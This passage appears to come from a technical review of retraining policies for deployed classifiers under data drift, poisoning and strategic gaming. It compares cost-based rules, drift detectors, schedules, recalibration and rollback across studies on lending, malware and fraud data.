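where α = c / (eN) is the cost-to-performance ratio. A lender that makes 1,000 decisions a month and loses $500 per error has an eN of $500,000. If retraining costs $20,000, α is 0.04. Retraining then pays off if it lowers the monthly error rates by more than four percentage points in total, for instance by one point in each of the next five months.

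Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If training on one more period of data changes the error rate by at most G, the best plan for T periods has at most T − √(α/G) retrainings. With an α of 0.9, a G of half a percentage point and 12 periods, the limit is below zero, so the lender should not retrain that year. The limit does not hold when retraining costs less than one period's possible gain, because the formula always gives a number below T, but if retraining is almost free, the best plan may be to retrain in every period.

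The ideal plan depends on future error rates, which Regol and colleagues forecast with a linear regression on the model's age, the dates of training and use, and a summary of how far the data have shifted. They retrain when doing so lowers the 95th percentile of the forecast total cost. They compared this rule with drift detectors and with CARA, an earlier method that takes costs into account. One of the detectors, ADWIN, checks for a difference between the older and newer parts of a window of data, in this case the outcomes.

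The table shows results for a dataset of Australian electricity prices, with costs in units of eN.

| Rule | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Fixed schedule chosen by CARA | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| CARA, performance threshold | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Forecasting rule | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
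| Best plan in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often whether retraining was cheap or expensive, because its alarm rule does not include cost. The forecasting rule retrained more often when retraining was cheap, but still less than half as often as the ideal plan.

ADWIN and the fixed schedule each retrained once on average, so this is a rare comparison in which drift detection and a schedule used the same number of retrainings. Average accuracy was 70% with ADWIN and 69% with the schedule, a difference smaller than the variation between trials.

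Across a range of values of α, the forecasting rule had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, while CARA did slightly better on flight delays. One dataset involved deliberate deception, since the task was to identify fake Yelp reviews. The choice of rule made little difference there, and the five lowest costs among the ten rules were within 0.5% of each other.

### Four hundred malware experiments

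Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested label-free retraining triggers on 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families. In each task, a classifier had to tell one family's apps from another's. The researchers sorted the first family's apps by date and divided them into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing. They ran 400 experiments, one for each combination of 20 ordered pairs of families, four types of classifier and five retraining rules.

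Without retraining, the best classifier had an average accuracy of 0.842. With retraining at every batch, the best was a neural network, which reached 0.967. The table shows the neural network's results under all five rules. Each trigger had an adjustable sensitivity, and the figures are for a setting near the middle of the best trade-offs between accuracy and retraining.

| Retraining rule | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
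|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.825 | all |
| MMD | 0.938 | over 69% |
| Clustering | 0.948 | over 58% |
| One-class boundary | 0.949 | over 65% |
| Every batch | 0.967 | none |

The clustering trigger groups the apps in each pair of neighbouring batches and starts retraining if the separation between the groups changes by more than a threshold. The one-class trigger draws a boundary around most of the apps in one batch. It starts retraining if the ratio of apps outside the boundary to apps inside changes too much in a later batch.

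The clustering trigger achieved about 87% of the improvement that constant retraining did, with at most 42% as many retrainings. But this does not show that detection was useful, because retraining often has diminishing returns, and a schedule that retrained at every second or third batch might have done just as well. The study did not test such a schedule; its "periodic" rule retrained at every batch. Isolating the value of detection would require comparing each trigger with a fixed schedule that used the same number of retrainings.

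Two other features of the design limit the results. The classifiers never had to tell malware from harmless apps, the distinction that an evader tries to blur. The researchers also assumed that the correct labels were available as soon as retraining was triggered, but in practice analysts might need weeks to identify a new variant.

They also tuned each classifier on its own batch's test apps, and they describe the results as an upper bound rather than a realistic procedure. This tuning favours frequent retraining, because a classifier that stays in use is tested on later apps it was not tuned on. The researchers also found the triggers' best settings using the test results, which an operator would not have in advance.

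The comparison family never changed, so half of every test consisted of the same 20 apps. The dates are also unreliable, since the earliest is January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale.

Two studies of computing infrastructure also compare drift triggers with frequent schedules. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of computing capacity forecasts, a drift trigger halved the number of retrainings compared with a monthly schedule and gave more accurate forecasts for half of the time series. Retraining every two months would also have halved the number of retrainings, without a detector.

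*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) shows that results depend heavily on the choice of detector. On data from Alibaba, a KS test on all the features never found drift, so the model was no more accurate than one that was never retrained, and the monitoring used extra energy. On data from Google, two other KS detectors raised alarms so often that they used more energy than periodic retraining. For each of the three datasets, at least one detector saved energy without reducing the AUROC, but an operator would have to know in advance which one to choose.

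### Retraining with a limited budget

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares several rules for deciding when to retrain, each with the same maximum number of retrainings. A schedule spaced them evenly. An error-threshold rule retrained when the recent error rate exceeded a limit, and an ADWIN rule retrained when it detected a change in the error rate. The old model stayed in use during the time it took to train and deploy each new one. The study covers 3,933 runs on simulated data, network-intrusion records and Lending Club loans.

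Each simulated stream had 10,000 cases and a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. Halfway through, the relation between inputs and outcome changed abruptly, changed gradually or began to alternate between two states. The table shows accuracy in the second half of the stream for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Rule | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Alternating states |
|---|---|---|---|
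| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN on errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule was clearly best after abrupt and gradual changes. The error threshold did better when the relation kept alternating, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the network-intrusion data, the schedule beat ADWIN by 27 percentage points after an abrupt change, although Dasari had only three versions of that stream.

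The error-threshold rule often used up its retraining budget too early. When deployment was fast, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the change and never afterwards. With slower deployment, its accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49% to 72%, because the rule could not trigger another retraining while one was in progress and so had some retrainings left when the change came.

The threshold may have been too low. Dasari set it at an error rate of 27%, slightly above the measured normal rate of 23.8%. Yet models retrained on schedule still had an average error rate of about 30% after an abrupt change. That average includes errors made before the first retrained model was in use, but a retrained model's normal error rate may also be close to the threshold. A better-tuned rule might have done much better.

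By contrast, ADWIN used only 30% of its budget under gradual change, because the error rate rose too slowly to differ clearly between the older and newer parts of its window.

Delays can also disrupt a retraining schedule. With 20 retrainings planned for 10,000 cases, one is due every 500 cases. If training and deployment take 520 cases, the previous model has not yet been deployed when the next retraining is due, so the system skips every second retraining. An operator can avoid this by making the interval longer than the delay.

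The choice of retraining rule made little difference for models that also updated slightly after every new case. None of the 54 comparisons between rules, including never retraining, showed a difference large enough to meet Dasari's standard for practical importance. But updating this way requires the correct outcome immediately after each prediction. Dasari did not test delayed outcomes, so the result does not apply to a lender that waits a year or more for them.

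Dasari also considered a set of 590,000 online payments but rejected it. Of its 428 features, 190 had shifted significantly by the second half, yet the model's performance did not fall consistently. A trigger based on input drift would probably have caused retraining with little benefit. Errors were also a poor signal, because fraud was rare and the error rate fluctuated. In 51 of 54 trial settings, false alarms used up ADWIN's whole budget before the point where Dasari had divided the data.

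### Retraining or recalibrating a credit model

Recalibration takes less work than retraining and is sometimes enough. It adjusts a model's probabilities to match recent outcomes but leaves its ranking of borrowers almost unchanged. In the earlier example of a recession that doubled every applicant's odds of default, the ranking was still correct, so recalibration would have solved the problem.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared retraining with recalibration on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and evaluated four policies on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. To total each policy's interventions, they counted a retraining as five units and a recalibration as one. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the sum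 of the average absolute yearly changes in AUROC and calibration error.

| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered repairs | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration brought the probabilities closer to the real default rates, but it could not improve the ranking. It also raised volatility, perhaps because each adjustment was fitted to a single year's loans. Yearly retraining gave the best ranking and the lowest calibration error.

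The triggered policy computed a drift score by combining the average KS distance of the numerical features with the average Jensen-Shannon divergence of the categorical ones. If the score was low, the policy did nothing. If the score was moderate, it recalibrated the model only if the calibration error was also high. If the score was high, it retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if the AUROC or calibration had deteriorated.

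The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years, and achieved about 60% of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining. These updates have a total cost of 7, so the reported 12 probably includes the initial training, which was not counted for the policy without updates. The triggered policy's lower volatility is weaker evidence in its favour. A lower-cost version with only one recalibration had more volatility but a lower calibration error (0.026 instead of 0.032). A lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates might well prefer that version.

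Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds after calculating results for the same nine years, so a lender in 2010 could not have known which thresholds to use. They also did not compare the policy with a single retraining in a year chosen without the drift score. Any well-timed retraining might have captured much of the gain.

The uncertainty about volatility is also large. The 95% intervals for all four policies overlap, and the volatility of the model without updates is just below its own interval. This is probably because the researchers estimated the intervals by drawing years at random, which puts the years out of order and exaggerates year-to-year changes.

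The policies also recalibrate using the outcomes of the previous year's loans, but a real lender would not yet know how many of those borrowers will default. A fairer trial would reveal each outcome only when the lender would have learned it.

### Seventeen strategies and two delays

Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, included such delays in a test with the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas. The bank uses machine learning to find suspicious transactions for manual inspection. Simonetto built a model following the bank's instructions and used almost 1.1 million transactions spanning 5.6 years. Outcomes arrived after ten days, and each new model went into use four weeks after training.

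The test covered 17 strategies, including never retraining, fixed schedules and many drift detectors. The detectors monitored the inputs, the model's errors or its uncertainty. Simonetto tuned them on the earlier data, then plotted each strategy's Matthews correlation coefficient against its number of retrainings. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. From the plot, readers can compare detectors and schedules that retrain about equally often.

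Fixed schedules did best with up to seven retrainings. Between seven and 22, neither schedules nor detectors had a clear advantage. Above 22, detectors that monitored errors did best. One of them, HDDM-W, needed only 32 retrainings to match the score of a schedule with 136 (both round to 0.5871).

Detectors that monitored the inputs did worse. A setting is efficient within a group if no other setting in the group achieved at least the same score with fewer retrainings, or a better score with the same number. A statistical test on the inputs had 25 settings that were efficient among its own settings, but none remained efficient when Simonetto compared the settings of all the strategies. A measure of the divergence between old and new inputs kept two of its six efficient settings in that comparison, and HDDM-W kept all 17.

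Simonetto then repeated the test without delays. The best score rose to 0.5909, so an evaluation that ignores delays overstates the benefits of retraining. Simonetto estimates that 0.01 points correspond to about 3,000 transactions, so the difference is roughly 1,100 transactions. Page-Hinkley, another error detector, now had the best score, and HDDM-W had only two efficient settings instead of 17. A bank that tests detectors without delays could therefore choose the wrong one.

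The best settings also depended on the length of the delay. When Simonetto halved the deployment time without retuning, only one of the 17 HDDM-W settings stayed efficient, while all four efficient schedules did. When the deployment time doubled, 16 of the 17 settings and three of the four schedules stayed efficient. A bank that speeds up its approval process may therefore have to retune its detector.

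In tests without delays, tuning the model's settings once before deployment helped more than retraining it often. Tuning raised the score by about 0.02, while retraining every 20,000 transactions instead of every 400,000 added less than 0.005.

On public data about Lending Club loans and electricity prices, Simonetto again found that ignoring delays overstated the benefits and changed the ranking of methods. Error detectors again did best when many retrainings were allowed, but schedules no longer had an advantage when few were allowed.

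These results seem to conflict with Dasari's, in which schedules usually beat triggers based on errors. One explanation is that Simonetto tried many settings of many detectors, while Dasari used one setting of each rule per dataset. More settings give a method more chances to do well, and Simonetto identified the efficient ones after seeing the final results. Error detectors can therefore reduce the number of retrainings, but a bank cannot count on choosing a good setting in advance. A delay of ten days is also short, and a lender that waits a year for outcomes would receive the same warning much later.

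### Acting unless the model is shown to be safe

The error triggers described so far respond only to evidence that performance has fallen. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes protective action unless there is evidence that the error rate is acceptable. The system checks the labels of a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds the owner's limit, the system acts, even though the actual error rate may be within the limit.

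Suppose the error limit is 10% and the model gets 4 of 100 sampled cases wrong. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of about 16% on the error rate, so the system would intervene. With 40 errors in 1,000 cases, the bound is about 8% and the model can continue as normal. Because the system checks repeatedly, it needs somewhat higher bounds than these. An owner who can get only a few labels will therefore intervene often, whether or not anything has changed.

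In tests on medical images, other images and simulated data, Lamaakal and colleagues report that their system had almost no periods of unsafe operation, at moderate cost, and did better than scheduled retraining. But the system can also hand cases to people, recalibrate the model or return to an earlier version, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing better times to retrain.

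*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares a monitoring loop with periodic retraining. When nothing changed, the loop never retrained the model, while the schedule retrained it three times. When the data changed without making the model worse, the loop saved money and kept performance at least as good. But for two kinds of change that did make the model worse, the study could not establish that the loop performed as well as the schedule, within the allowed margin. Even with scheduled retraining, performance was below the promised level in 83% of periods for one kind of change and 62% for the other, so retraining may not restore a model's performance, however well timed it is.

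### Four kinds of trigger

The table compares the triggers. All of them need outcomes for the retraining itself, but only some need outcomes to decide when to start.

| Trigger | Retrain when | Outcomes needed to decide | Evidence from trials | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | a set time has passed | no | Best after abrupt and gradual changes in Dasari; best up to seven retrainings at the bank in Simonetto | Retrains when nothing has changed and may be late after a sudden change |
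| Drift | the inputs have changed | no | Close to the accuracy of constant retraining in Berruz Chungata and colleagues; rarely efficient in Simonetto | Responds to harmless changes and misses those confined to P(Y\|X) |
| Performance | errors have risen | yes | Matched 136 scheduled retrainings with 32 in Simonetto; usually lost to a schedule in Dasari | Late when labels are late; noise can use up the budget |
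| Cost | the forecast saving exceeds the cost | yes, from earlier periods | Lowest total cost on six of seven datasets in Regol and colleagues | Needs cost estimates and a predictable decline |

None of these trials used a violation of causal invariance to trigger retraining. Dasari's error rules come close in the simulated data. There, the input distribution stayed the same and only P(Y|X) changed, so a lasting rise in errors meant that P(Y|X) had changed. With real data, errors can also rise because harder cases have become more common.

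Rahman and Tabassum's calibration check is also related, because it compares each predicted risk with the actual default rate. But their policy doesn't use the check when the drift score is low. In the earlier case C, gaming left the share of old accounts unchanged, although account holders had become less likely to repay. If the other inputs were also stable, the policy would do nothing.

The trials also leave out people's response to the new model. Malware authors and fake reviewers produced some of the data, but the records were fixed before the experiments began, so nobody could adapt to a retrained classifier. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulation of repeated gaming, retraining on only the latest data never produced a stable model. The simulated comparison of monitors proposed earlier could also test invariance triggers, if the borrowers responded to each new model and the triggers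 were compared with a fixed schedule that retrained the same number of times.

Even a correct invariance alarm would not settle whether to retrain. In case B, invariance was violated because account holders' repayment rate fell to 83.3%. If the lender charges everyone the same interest rate and breaks even at 80% repayment, a retrained model would still approve all the holders, so retraining would not avoid any losses. If the lender breaks even at 85%, the retrained model would reject them all, including the 500 honest holders who still repay at 90%.

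## Choosing a response when the change may be an attack

Retraining usually relies on the newest data being the best guide to the future. That may not hold if someone is manipulating the model. An attacker may have added misleading examples to the new data, or people who gamed the old model may soon learn to game its replacement.

### How poisoned examples affect adaptation

Poisoning can trigger an unnecessary retraining. Korycki and Krawczyk also warned in 2020 that examples injected during a real change can contradict it and so slow or cancel the model's adaptation. If analysts can label only a few cases, false examples that look new can waste their time even when the analysts recognise every one as false.

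The effect of an attack depends on how the attacker arranges the examples. Scattered examples resemble noise and mainly interfere with adaptation to real changes. A large group of similar examples resembles a new population, so it can cause a false alarm and get past a filter that removes outliers.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress recent cases and reconstruct them. It tracks the reconstruction error from batch to batch and raises an alarm if the earlier trend no longer helps predict the later one. To limit the effect of poisoned data, training gives less weight to examples with extreme losses, and the network can switch off inputs that look like noise.

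The researchers tested the detector on 12 data streams. In one experiment, they mislabeled a random 5% to 25% of the examples. As this share rose, classifiers using five standard detectors became much less accurate, in many cases little better than chance. With the new detector, accuracy never fell sharply, even at 25%. The paper's summary scores are harder to interpret, because their formula measures lost performance but the researchers treat higher scores as better in the tables.

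Random wrong labels are a crude form of poisoning, and nobody designed these attacks to fool the new detector. The detector has no information about intent. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that poisoned examples will usually be a small, intermittent part of the data, while a real change will keep growing, but a patient attacker could imitate that growth.

Attackers may also be able to avoid triggering an alarm. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common drift detectors can miss changes that follow certain patterns.

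*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) considers a company whose analysts can inspect only the few hundred programs that have drifted most. The company also adds the most drifted programs to its next training set, so an attacker can poison that set by submitting programs that are harmless but unusual. Checking the labels doesn't remove these programs, because their labels are correct.

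Attacks that fooled the malware classifier did not always get past the drift detector. Larger alterations generally made the classifier more likely to accept a malicious program, but they could also make the program unusual enough for an analyst to inspect. Adding more poisoned programs sometimes made attacks less successful against detectors that compress and reconstruct their inputs. Yang and colleagues explain that such a detector has to tell the poisoned programs apart from one another and has little room to do so near the ordinary harmless ones, so it learns to place programs with the attacker's alterations further away, where they look more suspicious.

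An owner should not rely on this effect, because it varied with the detector and the attack. The experiments also assumed that every program added to the training set came from the attacker, so they measured what poison can do once it is in the data, not how easily an attacker could get that much of it in.

### Retraining when people respond to each new model

Retraining can fail even if all the new data are genuine. If purchased accounts make account age less informative, a retrained credit model will give more weight to other features, and some of those may be just as easy to change, which would let applicants game the model again.

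Researchers study this cycle under the name "performative prediction". Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data after people have responded to that model. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises expected loss on D(θ_t)

*Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two goals. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each possible model is measured after people have responded to that model.

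According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ. Its slope must also change smoothly, at a rate of at most β, as the data or the parameters change. Finally, people's response must be weak enough that

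ε < γ / β

where ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. If any condition fails, the model may still settle, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The old-account example shows how a model can settle. Initially, the 500 holders repay at 90% and the 500 other applicants at 70%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose that in each round, 25 of the others pay to have an old account on their record for that round for every point of advantage the model gives holders. At 20 points, all 500 buy one, which reduces the true gap to 10 points. After retraining, only 250 buy one and the gap widens to 13.3 points. It then moves to 12.0 and 12.5, and eventually settles at about 12.4. The model's predictions are then correct on average, but about 309 people in every round still pay for accounts that don't make them safer borrowers.

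*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that cut-offs make people's responses change abruptly, so a stable model may not exist. Suppose the lender approves account holders only if at least 85% of them repay, and that it can learn how rejected holders would have repaid. At first 90% of holders repay, so the lender approves them. All the other applicants then buy accounts, the rate falls to 80%, and the lender stops approving holders. Nobody then has a reason to buy an account, so the rate returns to 90% and the cycle repeats.

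Training on several rounds of data can help to a limited extent. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that using the last two rounds instead of only the last one raises the limit on response strength, as the paper measures it, below which a stable model is guaranteed by about a third. With five rounds the advantage disappears, and with more than five the guarantee covers fewer cases than with one. In the cut-off example, pooling two rounds would not end the cycle, but the lender would approve account holders in one round out of three instead of one out of two.

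The model that repeated retraining settles on can be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen when there is only one stable model and retraining leads to it. For example, suppose a model consists of a single number θ between −1 and 1, its loss is θ²/2 − zθ, and people respond by setting z to 0.75θ. For any fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, moving it toward zero. But once people have responded, the loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ², or −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. Each retraining fits θ to the current data without accounting for how a θ farther from zero would change the data and lower the loss.

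*Performative Prediction* also identifies cases in which a stable model is close to optimal, and shows that penalizing large parameters can help retraining reach such a model. But if a lender's outcomes take 18 months to arrive, five rounds of retraining take seven and a half years, and by then the price of buying an account may have changed. A rule designed from the start to account for how people respond, like the robust one in the Kenyan experiment, avoids some of that wait.

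### Adding the risk of bad data to the decision

The basic inequality for retraining compares the expected benefit with the cost. The following extension is an illustration, not a result from any of the studies. Let p be the probability that a real change has occurred and q the probability that the new data are sound. Retraining brings a benefit B if the data are sound and causes damage L if they are not. With a retraining cost of C, the lender should retrain if

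p × [qB − (1 − q)L] > C

Suppose p is 0.6, B and L are both $100,000, and C is $20,000. If the data are certainly sound (q = 1), the left side is $60,000, which exceeds C, so the lender should retrain. If q is 0.6, the left side is 0.6 × ($60,000 − $40,000), or $12,000, and the lender should keep the old model. The break-even value of q is about 0.67.

This formula counts the damage from bad data only if a real change has also occurred. An attacker can poison the data during a stable period too, so a more cautious version counts the damage in both cases:

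pqB − (1 − q)L > C

The break-even value of q then rises to 75%. At a q of 70%, the first formula favours retraining and the second does not.

With the same numbers, suppose q is 0.6 and an investigation would reveal for certain whether the data are sound. If they are, the lender retrains and gains an average of $40,000 after costs. Otherwise, it keeps the old model. Without the investigation, the lender's best choice is to do nothing, so the investigation is worth up to 60% of $40,000, or $24,000.

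Estimating q is the hardest part in practice. The value of q also depends on what caused the alarm, because a sudden group of unusual records is more likely to contain poisoned data if outsiders can submit data freely and have something to gain.

### Returning to an earlier model

If a newly retrained model performs badly, its owner can restore the old one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called RAR that can retrain a model, alert staff or restore the previous version. RAR retrains only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. If there is an alarm but either of the other conditions is unmet, RAR alerts staff and keeps the current model.

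Each retrained model is tested first on a fifth of the traffic and then on all of it. RAR restores the old model if the new one is less accurate by more than a set margin, does worse than always predicting the most common outcome, or is receiving data that look corrupted.

The researchers compared RAR with simpler policies on 13 data streams. In one, which used data on electricity prices, they reversed the labels from a certain point onwards. Across 30 runs, RAR retrained an average of twice per run before that point, while a policy that retrained after every alarm did so 17 times. Some of these retrainings may have been useful, because electricity prices also changed naturally.

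Retraining less often did not improve overall results. Sadeghian and colleagues scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. When the penalty for one retraining equaled that for one error, RAR scored 29,868 on the electricity stream, compared with 31,093 for retraining after every alarm and 32,335 for retraining on a schedule.

The researchers had predicted that RAR would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but the results contradicted this. At the same low cost, removing the trial, and with it the rollbacks, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The trial had rejected many new models that would have helped. On a stream with subtly corrupted inputs, where the researchers had expected rollback to help, RAR scored about 8% lower than the policy that retrained after every alarm.

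RAR was more competitive when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat retraining after every alarm, retraining on a schedule and never retraining over some range of costs. The lowest of these ranges began where one retraining cost as much as 41 errors. The lender in the earlier example pays $20,000 to retrain and loses $500 per error, so one retraining costs it as much as 40 errors, just below the lowest range.

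After a rollback, the owner must also decide how long to suspend retraining. In all 30 runs of a follow-up experiment, a fixed suspension of 5,000 cases was still in force when a real change arrived. A suspension that ended once the data looked clean had already finished. Sadeghian and colleagues designed this data stream after an earlier one had shown no difference, so the result shows that a fixed suspension can overlap a real change, but not how often it does.

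The corruption in these experiments was a simulated fault, not an attack. Some poisoned models make mistakes only on inputs the attacker has prepared, so they could pass a trial on ordinary traffic. Rollback helps only if the owner has kept a version from before the poisoning.

### Repairing the data

Retraining is usually the wrong response to a broken data pipeline, because the model would learn from the faulty records. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, try to separate such faults from changes in the population. For example, a music service might record less listening because customers have lost interest or because the software failed to match some of them to their listening history. Only customers who have lost interest are more likely to cancel.

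The method first reproduces the fault in old records with known outcomes, for instance by deleting the same share of values. It then reweights the records to match the current population, using only features that the fault has not affected. The model's performance on these reweighted records is an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the calculation without the fault shows how much a repair would help.

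In one set of tests, the researchers added missing values to data from a music service. Their estimates of the model's accuracy were wrong by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 12.3 points for reproducing only the fault and 4.9 for ordinary reweighting with all the features.

In a simulated 12-week deployment with several faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to how much repairing it would help. One failure affected many customer profiles, but repairing it would have improved the model very little. In another week, restoring an outdated summary of customers' activity would have lowered the model's score.

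The researchers simulated all the faults and mostly assumed that the owner had already identified them. The method also depends on the relation between the true features and the outcome staying the same. It missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when cancellations almost doubled.

Gaming resembles a pipeline fault in that buying an old account changes a person's record without changing their risk. But a purchased account may not leave the kind of trace that a failed match can leave in a software log. If the lender could identify the purchased accounts, ignoring them would be better than retraining. In case B, the lender could then approve the 500 honest holders and reject only the 250 buyers, even at the 85% break-even rate, at which a retrained model would reject all 750.

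### Choosing among several actions

The system that Lamaakal and colleagues describe chooses among seven actions, each with an assumed cost. Doing nothing costs 0 units, recalibrating the model 0.2, handing cases to people 0.3, adapting the model to unlabelled data 1, returning to an earlier model 1.5 and retraining 12. The system can also request labels at 0.05 units each.

The system uses drift statistics, the model's confidence and any available labels to estimate the probability of four situations: no drift, covariate shift, concept drift and a change confined to one subgroup. If the upper bound on the error rate is within the owner's limit, the system chooses an action that uses few resources and suits the most likely situation. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system first hands cases to people, then returns to an earlier model or retrains when its limits on how often it can intervene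 allow.

The table shows the results for images of tissue from several hospitals, with an error limit of 20%.

| Policy | Violations of the limit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 46 | 3.2 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 41.5 |
| Choose actions without the upper bound | 7 | 18.7 |
| Full system | 0 | 24.6 |

The upper bound removed the last seven violations at a moderate extra cost. However, Lamaakal and colleagues did not test the system against manipulation, and none of its four situations represents an attack. If gaming looked like ordinary concept drift, the system might retrain on the gamed data. Its random label checks would still reveal a rise in errors if the people checking the cases could recognise the manipulated ones.

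### First responses to each combination of signals

The table below combines a drift statistic, an invariance test on all the model's inputs and an estimate of loss based on randomly chosen labelled cases. "No" means only that the monitor has raised no alarm. A lender may have to wait a year or more for the second and third signals. Until then, it can look for the source of any drift and send doubtful applications to staff. Both steps are easier to reverse than retraining.

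If only the loss estimate raises an alarm, the model itself may have changed, because a fixed model's expected loss cannot rise while the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes stays the same. The other explanations are wrong labels, chance, or a distribution change that the other two tests missed.

The advice about gaming rests on argument, because none of the trials compared these responses against people who were adapting to them.

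| Drift | Invariance violation | Rising loss | Likely causes | First response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No change, or one that the tests missed | Keep the model and test it on altered records | Experiments with robustness tests |
| Yes | No | No | A harmless change in who applies | Keep the model and find the source of the drift | Experiments with natural shifts |
| Yes | No | Yes | More cases that the model predicts badly, or evasion with new kinds of records | Send these cases to people and collect labels | Experiments for natural shifts, argument for evasion |
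| No | Yes | No | People acting on the predictions, or a change too small to matter | Check whether the owner's own decisions have changed | Argument |
| Yes | Yes | No | Gaming or a data fault that has done little harm so far | Verify the affected features and keep the model | Argument |
| No | Yes | Yes | A recession, a hidden cause, or gaming that leaves the mix of records unchanged | Recalibrate if the ranking still holds; otherwise check the new data and retrain | Experiments for natural changes, argument for gaming |
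| Yes | Yes | Yes | A pipeline fault, gaming or a wider change | Check the pipeline, then verify the features that moved, before any retraining | Experiments for simulated faults, argument for gaming |
| No | No | Yes | A bad model update, wrong labels, chance or a missed change | Check the labels and compare the model with its previous version | Argument; trials of automatic rollback had mostly poor results |
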